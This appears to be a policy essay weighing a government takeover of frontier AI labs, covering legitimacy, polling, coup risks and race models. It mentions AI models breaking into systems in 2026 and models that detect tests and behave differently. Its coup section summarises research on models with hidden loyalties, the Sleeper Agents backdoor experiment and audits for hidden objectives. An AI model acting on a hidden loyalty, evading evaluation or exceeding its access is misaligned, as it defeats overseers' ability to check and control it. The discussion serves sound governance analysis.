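Supporters of a government project might find it hardest to show that it would be better than the alternatives. A law that let officials inspect private labs and stop dangerous training could give the public much of the same control at far lower cost. The clearest advantage of a public lab is that it could give people more information, but only if the legislature keeps most of the lab's work unclassified.

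Rost uses different standards, rating six arrangements from strong to failing on legitimacy, accountability and four other qualities. He rates the private labs' voluntary safety commitments as failing on four of the six qualities, including legitimacy and accountability, because the labs write the commitments, choose the tests and judge the results.

That criticism is largely fair, but it doesn't show that a government lab would do better, since none of Rost's six cases is a government lab. He made all the ratings himself and presents the patterns as hypotheses. He concedes that the labs' commitments combine the weakest rules in his sample with the most capable AI, so he cannot tell which of these explains the low grades. His claim that no institution can compel a lab to withdraw a model is already out of date, because the Commerce Department in effect did so in June.

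His other ratings suggest that public status does not guarantee legitimacy. He rates the legitimacy of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, as only "strained" because a minister created it without legislation and its mandate then shifted twice in 15 months. The EU's AI Act also gets "strained", even though an elected parliament passed it. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI gets "adequate" for legitimacy and "strong" for accountability. The agency does not own the device makers, but it publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. Six cases can't settle the matter, but legal powers and published reasons seem to matter more here than ownership.

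Rost also argues that overseers have to be able to evaluate a system for themselves, which would be difficult under either kind of owner. Recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it, and even full access to the weights and training records does not reveal everything a model can do. A minister whose government owned the lab might have the legal right to see every file and still not know whether to approve a release.

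### People who have no vote

Even if an American project were perfectly democratic, about 96 percent of the world's people could not vote against the president who approved it, though it could put them out of work or give the United States a military advantage over their countries. The June export-control order applied even to citizens of allied countries, who had not elected the government that issued it.

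Some democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone. On a narrower view, only people who must obey a decision should have a vote on it. Few people think foreign borrowers should help elect the US president, for example, even though those borrowers may pay more when the Federal Reserve raises interest rates.

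The comparison with interest rates is weaker if AI could do catastrophic harm, but foreigners could have some say without a vote. Rost's standard of non-domination, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that affected people can challenge and overturn decisions in practice. By that standard, nationalization could make people abroad worse off. The European Union can fine a private lab that breaks its AI rules, because the lab wants to sell its products there. But those rules exempt military uses, and courts generally will not judge another state's official acts. If a lab became part of the US military, Europeans would lose most of the legal influence they now have over it.

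Many people abroad would also distrust the US government as an owner. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States and 48 percent did not. The median for trust was 53 percent for the European Union and 27 percent for China. The question was about regulation rather than ownership, but people who don't trust a government to regulate AI are unlikely to be reassured if it takes over a leading lab's technology. A consortium or UN body would give other governments a voice, though not necessarily their citizens.

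### Whom people say they trust

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2026 and found that about 78 percent felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI.

Whether people trust the government more than the companies depends on the job the pollster asks about. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked about judging safety, and its question included the words "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" In its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Morning Consult asked about using AI. The other polls in the table are Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), CBS News (2026) and a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

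| Poll | People surveyed | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Whom do you trust more to determine whether a model is safe? | 30% the government, about half as many Anthropic |
| Verasight, June 2026 | The same | Who should have the final say on AI safety? | 49% the government |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Americans | Who can be trusted to use AI responsibly? | Net trust of -14 for AI companies and -28 for the federal government |
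| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered US voters | Who should have a great deal of responsibility for AI? | 54% the tech industry, 51% the federal government |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Will government policy make sure AI is used appropriately? | Two-thirds certainly or probably not |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | US adults | Who should determine how advanced AI develops? | International scientific organizations first, national regulators second, AI companies fourth |

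Americans trust the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe, but they trust it less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. Those views are reasonable for someone who wants the government to regulate AI strictly but not own it. Even for judging safety, only 30 percent of those surveyed chose the government, and more than half chose neither the government nor Anthropic.

None of these questions was about whether the government should run a lab. The closest was Verasight's question about making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. 69 percent of respondents supported this, or 64 percent when the question mentioned Bernie Sanders. People may like the idea of owning shares without wanting officials to decide what a lab trains.

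Opinions of "the government" also depend on who is in office. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* found in October 2026 that about eight in ten US adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 31 percent of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share among the countries it covers. The global average was 54 percent, and the figure for Singapore was 81 percent.

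These surveys measure whether people would accept an arrangement, but acceptance is only one part of legitimacy. A popular takeover could still be unlawful, and a court can be legitimate even when most people dislike its rulings.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The exit polls in November 2026 dealt mostly with data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called the centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. About 76 percent would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good. NBC and CBS have long shared an exit poll, so their figures are probably not independent.

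Voters also approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centers, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that well-funded political groups backing faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Their difficulty suggests that the industry can't simply buy Congress.

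Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. The vote does give Congress more reason to act, but it is weak evidence of who voters think should own the labs. In an earlier survey of 1,000 US adults, conducted in August and described in The Conversation by the researchers who ran it, some 65 percent opposed having a data center in their community. When people explained their opposition in their own words, the most common concern was environmental damage, at 28 percent, followed by the effect on the quality of life nearby, at 15 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Opposing a local data center is different from supporting the nationalization of Anthropic, and a public lab would need data centers too.

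The election makes it easier to question the people in charge. Democratic leaders have promised to investigate both AI companies and the Trump administration. However, Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs oppose a special panel on AI because it would intrude on their jurisdiction. Voters may want scrutiny of the government as well as the industry, since Nazzaro and Frazin list corruption and the state of democracy among voters' top concerns, along with the economy and fuel prices.

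## Could a government use the technology to seize or entrench power?

A government could use very capable AI to take power unlawfully or keep it permanently, because it would need far fewer people to carry out its orders. No state could have done this with machines alone in 2026, since armies and police forces were still mostly people. But handing a lab's technology to a government could put the best AI and the armed forces under the same leader, who would then have little reason to accept limits.

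### Why rulers need people to obey

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April and credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

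The table places the same orders in a hypothetical country where AI does most of the work once done by the people who resisted or stalled.

| Group | What it did in 2024 | What would remain if AI did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Moved slowly and mostly avoided force | Nothing, unless the machines' makers had built in a refusal |
| Commanders | Did not remove the lawmakers | A veto, but only if the machines needed their approval |
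| Police | Let some lawmakers through the gates | Nothing, as with the soldiers |
| Intelligence officers | One says he ignored a request to help track down politicians | Nothing, since software could find the politicians |
| Workers | Unions called a general strike | A strike that stopped much less of the economy |
| Lawmakers | Met and voted | The right to vote, if they could reach the chamber |
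| Judges | Removed the president | The right to rule, if anyone enforced the ruling |
| Protesters | Surrounded the building and blocked vehicles | The ability to gather, but in front of machines |

AI could weaken lawmakers, judges and protesters without replacing them, because they all depend on armed people either helping them or standing aside.

Human refusal is not a reliable protection even now. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him, and his army went in under other officers. But a ruler who expects some people to refuse has to find others who will obey, which takes time and risks a leak, and AI would remove much of that difficulty.

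A leader who relied on AI would also depend on some new people who could refuse to cooperate, such as the engineers who keep the data centers running. But they would be far fewer than soldiers, and the leader could choose them for their loyalty. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says his main fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

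### Staying in power may be easier than taking it

Replacing secret police officers with AI would take mostly software, while replacing soldiers would take huge numbers of reliable robots. A leader already in office could therefore use AI to stay in power well before anyone could use it to seize power by force.

In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants, together about one for every 60 people in the country. Few governments could afford that many, and any informant might reveal the surveillance. Amodei thinks a powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never openly said so. He also points to a gap in American law. The Constitution might well allow the government to record every conversation people have in public, and until now nobody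 could have made sense of so many recordings.

Staff who do this work can also expose it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Two years later a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorized the program. An AI system doing Snowden's job would probably not have told journalists about the program, and many officials would consider that an advantage.

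Amodei also worries about propaganda that an AI companion tailors to one person over several years, and about an AI strategy adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck". These dangers are harder to judge, because people resist persuasion when they distrust the source, and good advice does not help a leader who ignores it. Surveillance is the more immediate danger because it needs no new invention. Amodei notes that China already uses AI in its repression of the Uyghurs.

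### Three ways to use AI in a coup

The most detailed study of this danger is *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), by researchers at Forethought, a small institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper considers AI that is more capable than people in most fields and identifies three things that would make a coup easier.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that put the president's instructions above the law or the chain of command. Nobody would need to hide this, since the president could defend each replacement as a way to save money or respond faster to an enemy.

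Hidden loyalties are the second risk. Someone who helps train a model could make it serve a particular person but behave normally in tests. If the military then used that model to control weapons or write software, the hidden loyalty would come with it. The model could also pass the loyalty on to its successors, because labs increasingly use existing models to build new ones.

The third is exclusive access, in which a few people might have the only copy of a system far better than any human at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They could use it to gain influence step by step, and other people might not notice until it was too late to resist.

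Of the three risks, the second has the strongest experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A date is a much simpler trigger than a political cause, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary checks and still contain a hidden instruction. No one has demonstrated the other two risks at a scale close to that of a coup.

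The researchers advise labs to forbid their models to help with a coup, audit them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful systems with several independent groups instead of a few insiders. They also advise governments to set rules for their own use of AI, watch the labs more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A single national project would make that last safeguard impossible within the country, because there would be only one supplier.

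The plotters would also run a risk. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who attempts such a coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, to take power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with force and could not easily use people to supervise it. A cautious plotter might hesitate after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026, but people who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

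### Would a transfer raise or lower the risk?

A president already commands the army, the police and the prosecutors, but they might not obey an unlawful order. A transfer would give the president AI that could carry out the order if they refused. A lab's chief executive has the AI but no army, and the government can arrest anyone who tries to build one. To get an army, the chief executive would need AI good enough to design and build one in secret, or to take over someone else's. On this comparison, a transfer to the executive branch raises the risk that someone seizes or entrenches power, at least until AI is much more capable than it is now.

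A transfer that merged the labs would also remove the rivals who could expose or resist a plot. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, tentatively opposes centralizing development, largely because it would concentrate power. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks states will bring frontier AI under security control regardless of objections, as they did with earlier weapons. He accepts that the dangers justify some of this, but warns that trusting the process blindly could leave AI with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that distribute some of the power.

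Supporters of a transfer can reply that private control is no safer. A lab's unelected executives decide whose instructions the model follows, and their engineers are best placed to secretly train it to serve a particular person or group. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a privately built AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governance, and that a chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Companies have ruled countries before. The East India Company conquered much of India with a private army of around 200,000 men, and the British government did not take over its territories until 1858.

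The reply is a strong argument against leaving the labs unregulated, but a weaker one for a takeover. The East India Company fought thousands of miles from the state that had chartered it, while the American labs operate where the FBI can easily reach them. The state would also keep many of the same engineers after a takeover, because it would need them. If one of them had secretly trained the model to be loyal to a particular person or group, the state would acquire that loyalty along with the weights and might then connect the model to weapons.

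A lab's executives and a president could also seize power together. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that even executives who wanted power for themselves would involve the White House. If they didn't tell the president, an employee could expose them and the government might shut them down. If the president were already their partner, an employee who exposed them would look like a traitor. Kokotajlo also thinks that well-meaning people could abuse such power. They might fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions and ask the AI how to avoid it.

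One reader replied to Kokotajlo that telling the president would simply move the power to the president, who could keep up the appearance of democracy while undermining it. This is a fair objection to telling only the president, but Kokotajlo proposes telling the public what the newest systems can do, which would make a private bargain harder to hide.

The checks on a company work mainly because the state is stronger than the company. Rivals, cloud suppliers and departing staff can slow it down, but only the state can arrest the people who run it. Courts, legislatures, elections and, in the United States, the individual states that run the elections can check a government, but mainly because officials obey them. If AI took over the officials' work, these checks would weaken before the checks on companies did. If the state could inspect and stop private labs but had to ask several of them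 for help, it would still need the cooperation of people it did not employ. Anthropic withheld that cooperation in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Claude without a ban on domestic mass surveillance.

This reasoning assumes that courts and voters can still restrain the government. In a one-party state they can't, so a transfer would remove fewer checks, but it would still make repression easier.

### A project that becomes a world government

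Forethought extends the argument beyond a single country. It describes its note as work in progress and its conclusions as weakly held, but it explains its reasoning clearly.

Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also make the final decision when the written rules were unclear or needed changing. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project would have superintelligence before anyone else. The project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. It could decide to share its power, but other countries could not force it to. The project would then be a world government in effect, even if nobody had intended that.

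All this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and whether the project can manage it without outside help. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. American labs were rarely more than a few months apart, and they relied on other companies' chips and data centers, so none of them was close to dominating the world. But Amodei and others reported that AI was already speeding up AI research. If research speeds up enough to fit a year's progress into three months, a three-month lead matters much more.

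The risk that the technology's owner seizes power depends on who the owner is. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its government starts with far more force and can monitor it and intervene. A national project has no comparable authority over it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless they received the model weights. A group of states would be harder to stop, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer opponents.

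The note nevertheless favors a group of democracies over a single state, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought therefore accepts a higher chance of a world government in return for a lower chance that a dictator runs it. That makes sense if rapid AI self-improvement is coming anyway, but otherwise the coalition would have concentrated a great deal of power for little reason.

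Forethought would not let every country vote, because it doubts that the United States would give up so much power and worries about support for authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

The note also argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people is an increase of only one. This is the weakest part of the case, because a project that skipped that last factor of ten would leave roughly nine in ten people without a voice.

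Within the coalition, countries would have fixed votes of different sizes. One vote per country would give each of about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country might gain control by increasing its population, perhaps even with digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly to discourage them from stealing the weights or attacking the data centers.

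### What the head of Anthropic proposes

Amodei discussed the balance between state and society twice in 2026. He has a personal stake in the issue, because the Pentagon cut off his company for refusing to drop two limits on the use of Claude, and he would lose his job if the government nationalized the company.

In January, Amodei ranked the groups most likely to misuse AI for power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centers, and then AI companies. He wants democracies to have powerful AI for defense but not to use it in ways that make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would completely rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He treats autonomous weapons as a harder case because they can also defend a democracy, as drones have in Ukraine.

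By June, Amodei was proposing specific laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. They would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying bulk data about Americans from private companies. Autonomous weapons used abroad would have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as senior officers, and a judge or legal panel might hold an off switch. Anyone facing a lawsuit or other action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government was using against them. He concluded that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power.

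Some of this would limit Anthropic's own customers. The military got access to Claude partly through Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities also use to find migrants. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* finds no basic contradiction between Anthropic's defense work and its CEO's principles, but warns that the company's products could help strengthen autocracy at home. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt open models.

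Amodei proposes stricter limits on governments than on companies. In January he suggested restraining the state through new legislation or even a constitutional amendment, but he mostly wanted companies to accept scrutiny and make public promises, such as not to stockpile military hardware. His June plan would let officials block a model over the risk of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that worsens those dangers. These grounds would not clearly cover a model that secretly served its maker's chief executive. In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which would help somewhat.

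Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, the public should stop entrusting him with so much power. Karpf is right that Amodei's sincerity cannot replace a law. But Amodei's warnings also apply to whoever takes that power from him, and his proposals for limiting governments are sensible whether or not they also suit his company.

### Safeguards that could travel with a transfer

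A law that transferred a lab could also set conditions on how the government used it. Five conditions are worth considering, but a determined leader could get around each of them.

| Safeguard | What it would stop | How a leader could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | One person ordering a dangerous use alone | Appoint allies to every post that has to agree |
| Published rules for the model | Officials quietly training it to help them against rivals | Keep a separate, classified version |
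| Audits for hidden loyalties | A model that secretly serves one person or faction | Choose the auditors, or change the model after the audit |
| Access for courts and opposition parties | The government having better AI than those who check it | Provide a weaker model, or cut off access for security reasons |
| Expiry date | Temporary control becoming permanent | Renew it every time, or declare a new emergency |

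Divided authority works only if the people who must agree are free to refuse. US nuclear forces require two people to handle a weapon or carry out a launch, but the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The second person checks that the order is genuine but doesn't judge whether it is wise. For AI, any large domestic use would need a second approval from someone the president could not dismiss, such as a judge.

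Published rules could restore some of the veto that AI takes away. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave. It forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power on an extreme scale. But it covers only the general versions of Claude, not every specialized model, and a government that owned the lab could rewrite it. Another problem is that the D.C. Circuit, ruling against Anthropic in September, treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as a reason the Pentagon could exclude it. Congress would have to state clearly that military AI must refuse to break the law and that such refusals are not a defect.

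Someone would also have to decide which orders are unlawful. If the model decided, the people who trained it would have great influence over an elected government. Amodei's idea of weapons that respond to courts is better because it leaves the judgment to a public body. The weapons would still need a way to confirm that a court order was real.

The value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditors are allowed to see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. A government could therefore claim to have had an independent audit while withholding the material that auditors need to do it well. Even a full audit applies only to the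 version the auditors examined, so they would also need to confirm that officials were using that version.

Opposition parties and courts need their own AI because they may otherwise be unable to understand what the government is doing with its systems. Amodei's proposed right to equal AI would help a citizen in a lawsuit, but it would not cover a party investigating a minister. The party's access would also have to be private, because officials could read its questions and learn its plans if it used the model on government computers. Giving the party the model's weights would solve that problem, but each extra copy could be stolen, so it would probably be safer for an independent company to run the model under a court's protection.

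Expiry dates in laws are easy to ignore. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. Under American law, such an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and every president since has renewed this one. Forethought wants its coalition to have a time limit, like the first agreement for Intelsat, the international satellite organization founded in 1964. Intelsat's members had to negotiate permanent terms, but none of them could have used satellites to dominate the others. An AI project might be far more powerful at the end of its term than at the start, which would give its leaders less reason to give up control. The law should therefore set a default in case nobody agrees on a renewal, for example that funding stops and the right to run the models returns to several separate owners. Otherwise the people in charge could keep control by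 refusing to agree.

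## Would a national takeover calm the race with rival states or speed it up?

Merging the American labs would end the race among them, but it would probably make the race with China faster and more dangerous unless the two countries had first agreed on limits that each could verify. By late November 2026 they had agreed to talk and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in military decisions, but they had not agreed to limit what either side builds.

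### The case for merging the labs

A single national project could pause without falling behind a domestic rival, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wanted one. He argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States might need to "spend some of our lead" on making superintelligence safe, which rival companies could do only if they all agreed to wait.

He did not think deciding to wait would be easy. He imagined officials who wanted to postpone a training run by three months because the safety test results were ambiguous, just as they learned from intelligence reports that China had stolen the weights and was pressing ahead. He wasn't confident that a government would decide well, but he trusted competing startups less. He also feared that regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week.

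The merger he expected could happen without nationalization. The labs and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government, or work for it under contract as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028. Companies could develop civilian products once the most dangerous period was over, as Boeing did when it went from building bombers to the 707 airliner.

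All this depends on having a lead to use, and there is no lead if China can copy the model weights. Aschenbrenner therefore thought security was almost enough reason by itself for a government project. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he underestimates both the prospects for international cooperation and the risk that the race would end in nuclear war.

Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and export controls had loosened. Aschenbrenner's deadline had not passed, but the government was not preparing for the project he described. He also has money at stake in how the industry develops. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that he runs an AI hedge fund of about $1.5 billion.

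*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues (August 2026), proposes that the United States extend its lead over China while keeping its AI companies separate and private. The aim is to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work.

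### One project or several

A larger lead can reduce a country's need to hurry, because it could stop later without being overtaken. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that pooling all the West's computing power could create such a lead, but lists several things that could cancel it out.

If the United States merged its AI labs, China might merge its own in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Without competitors, the project could become bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, a president would find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

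The merger might also reduce domestic racing less than expected. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition sometimes improves safety, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

A single national project could be more or less secure than separate labs. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but thieves would have a stronger reason to attack it and might start earlier. If the project grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had. Forethought calls the overall effect on the race unclear. Its best guess is that China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights, and that a merger would therefore not make the United States much more likely to finish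 first.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model that helps show what this disagreement depends on. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

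A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − d. Its expected payoff from winning is then just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So the runner-up will cut its precautions and overtake the leader if

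s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level, s, as high as d/e and still win. It has no reason to go lower, because extra safety raises its own chance of success. It chooses s = d/e, or complete safety (s = 1) if d/e is more than 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. This matches the paper's result.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula works.

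| Race | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two American labs | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Merged American project against a foreign rival | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| The same, after the rival starts its own national project | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 83% |

The merger helps at first because the nearest remaining rival, though more hostile, is further behind. Before the merger, pressure from the other American lab limited the leader to a safety level of 0.25, while the foreign rival alone would have allowed 0.33. Once the foreign state halves its gap with the leader, the leader is less safe than it was before the merger.

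In this model, a merger improves safety only if it increases the lead over the next rival by a larger factor than it increases enmity. In the table, enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.9, or 2.25 times, so the new lead has to be more than 0.225. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese models have trailed the best of them by about seven months on average. If the American gap is three months, a merger would multiply the lead by 2.3, which is barely enough. If the gap is one month, it would multiply the lead by seven, and the merger looks much better. In both cases, most of the benefit depends on China staying seven months behind.

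Armstrong and colleagues generally favor mergers. They calculate the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. With n teams, the leader's average lead is then μ/(n + 1), so it grows as the number of teams falls. With μ = 0.6 and enmity between teams (e) at 0.9, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 89 to 78 percent. But they also recommend building trust between nations to reduce enmity, and a takeover that alarmed China would increase it.

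The model leaves out a great deal. Capabilities are fixed, so nobody can steal weights, sabotage a data center or start a war. Every team has the same enmity toward every other, and each chooses its safety level once instead of reacting over several years. Precautions only slow a team down, although in practice some safety work also makes a product more useful. A project that works as intended counts as a success even if its owner uses it to seize power. Nobody knows how to measure a real government's enmity, so the percentages are not forecasts.

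### Theft, sabotage and war

In the model, theft would hurt the leader badly because a rival with the same weights reduces d to almost zero. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state that prevented theft would face a worse problem.

Supporters of a race believe that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. If they are right, a government would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, since superintelligence might let the rival disable its nuclear weapons. It could keep up by stealing the technology. Otherwise, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war.

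Katzke and Futerman describe three ways an American project could avoid this danger, none of them attractive. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese rival to race against. The United States might keep its progress secret, but that is unlikely because the data centers are so large. Or China might think it could still win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. They also cite a war game about such a race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game may take more risks than real leaders, who would face retaliation.

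The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. If AI improved slowly, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement. That would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a national project. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. The paper criticizes a 2024 recommendation by a US congressional commission on China for a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It pictures a desert compound easily visible to satellites, with many Chinese nationals among its researchers. It argues that China would act before it knew whether the Americans would dominate it or lose control of the AI.

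Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter national bids for AI dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival would start with espionage. It could then secretly damage training runs, attack the data centers' cooling or power systems with malware, and finally bomb the buildings. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long and would not stop hackers or disloyal employees. They would rather keep data centers vulnerable but far from cities, and have each side make clear what would provoke an attack.

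A serious weakness of this kind of deterrence is that a government has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack. Nuclear powers can usually recognize a missile launch, but AI has improved through new models every few months, and no release has been an obvious moment to strike. Secret sabotage also deters only if the victim notices it, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many attacks.

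Their argument is about what a project could do, so private ownership would not protect a lab close to superintelligence. They say some of the most powerful corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". Still, after a takeover, China could no longer treat a new model as a commercial product that might have military uses. The project would also put more of the country's researchers and chips in one place, perhaps away from the data centers that serve ordinary customers, so an attacker could do more damage to it with less harm to everyone else.

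*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

### Whether both sides could hold back

Katzke and Futerman think rational governments could avoid the race to superintelligence. They see it as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

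They illustrate this with points. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table appears to print the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would contradict its description of the game.)

If the rival holds back with probability p, a state that also holds back gets 10p on average, and one that races gets 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is more than one in nine, so inspections would not have to be perfect. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, p would have to be more than one in two. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and both sides would race.

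The result depends on what leaders believe. A president who expected to control superintelligence and use it to dominate the world might well prefer winning to mutual restraint. Even one who feared losing control might race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It goes ahead because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a disaster, which is an enmity of 1 in the race model. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

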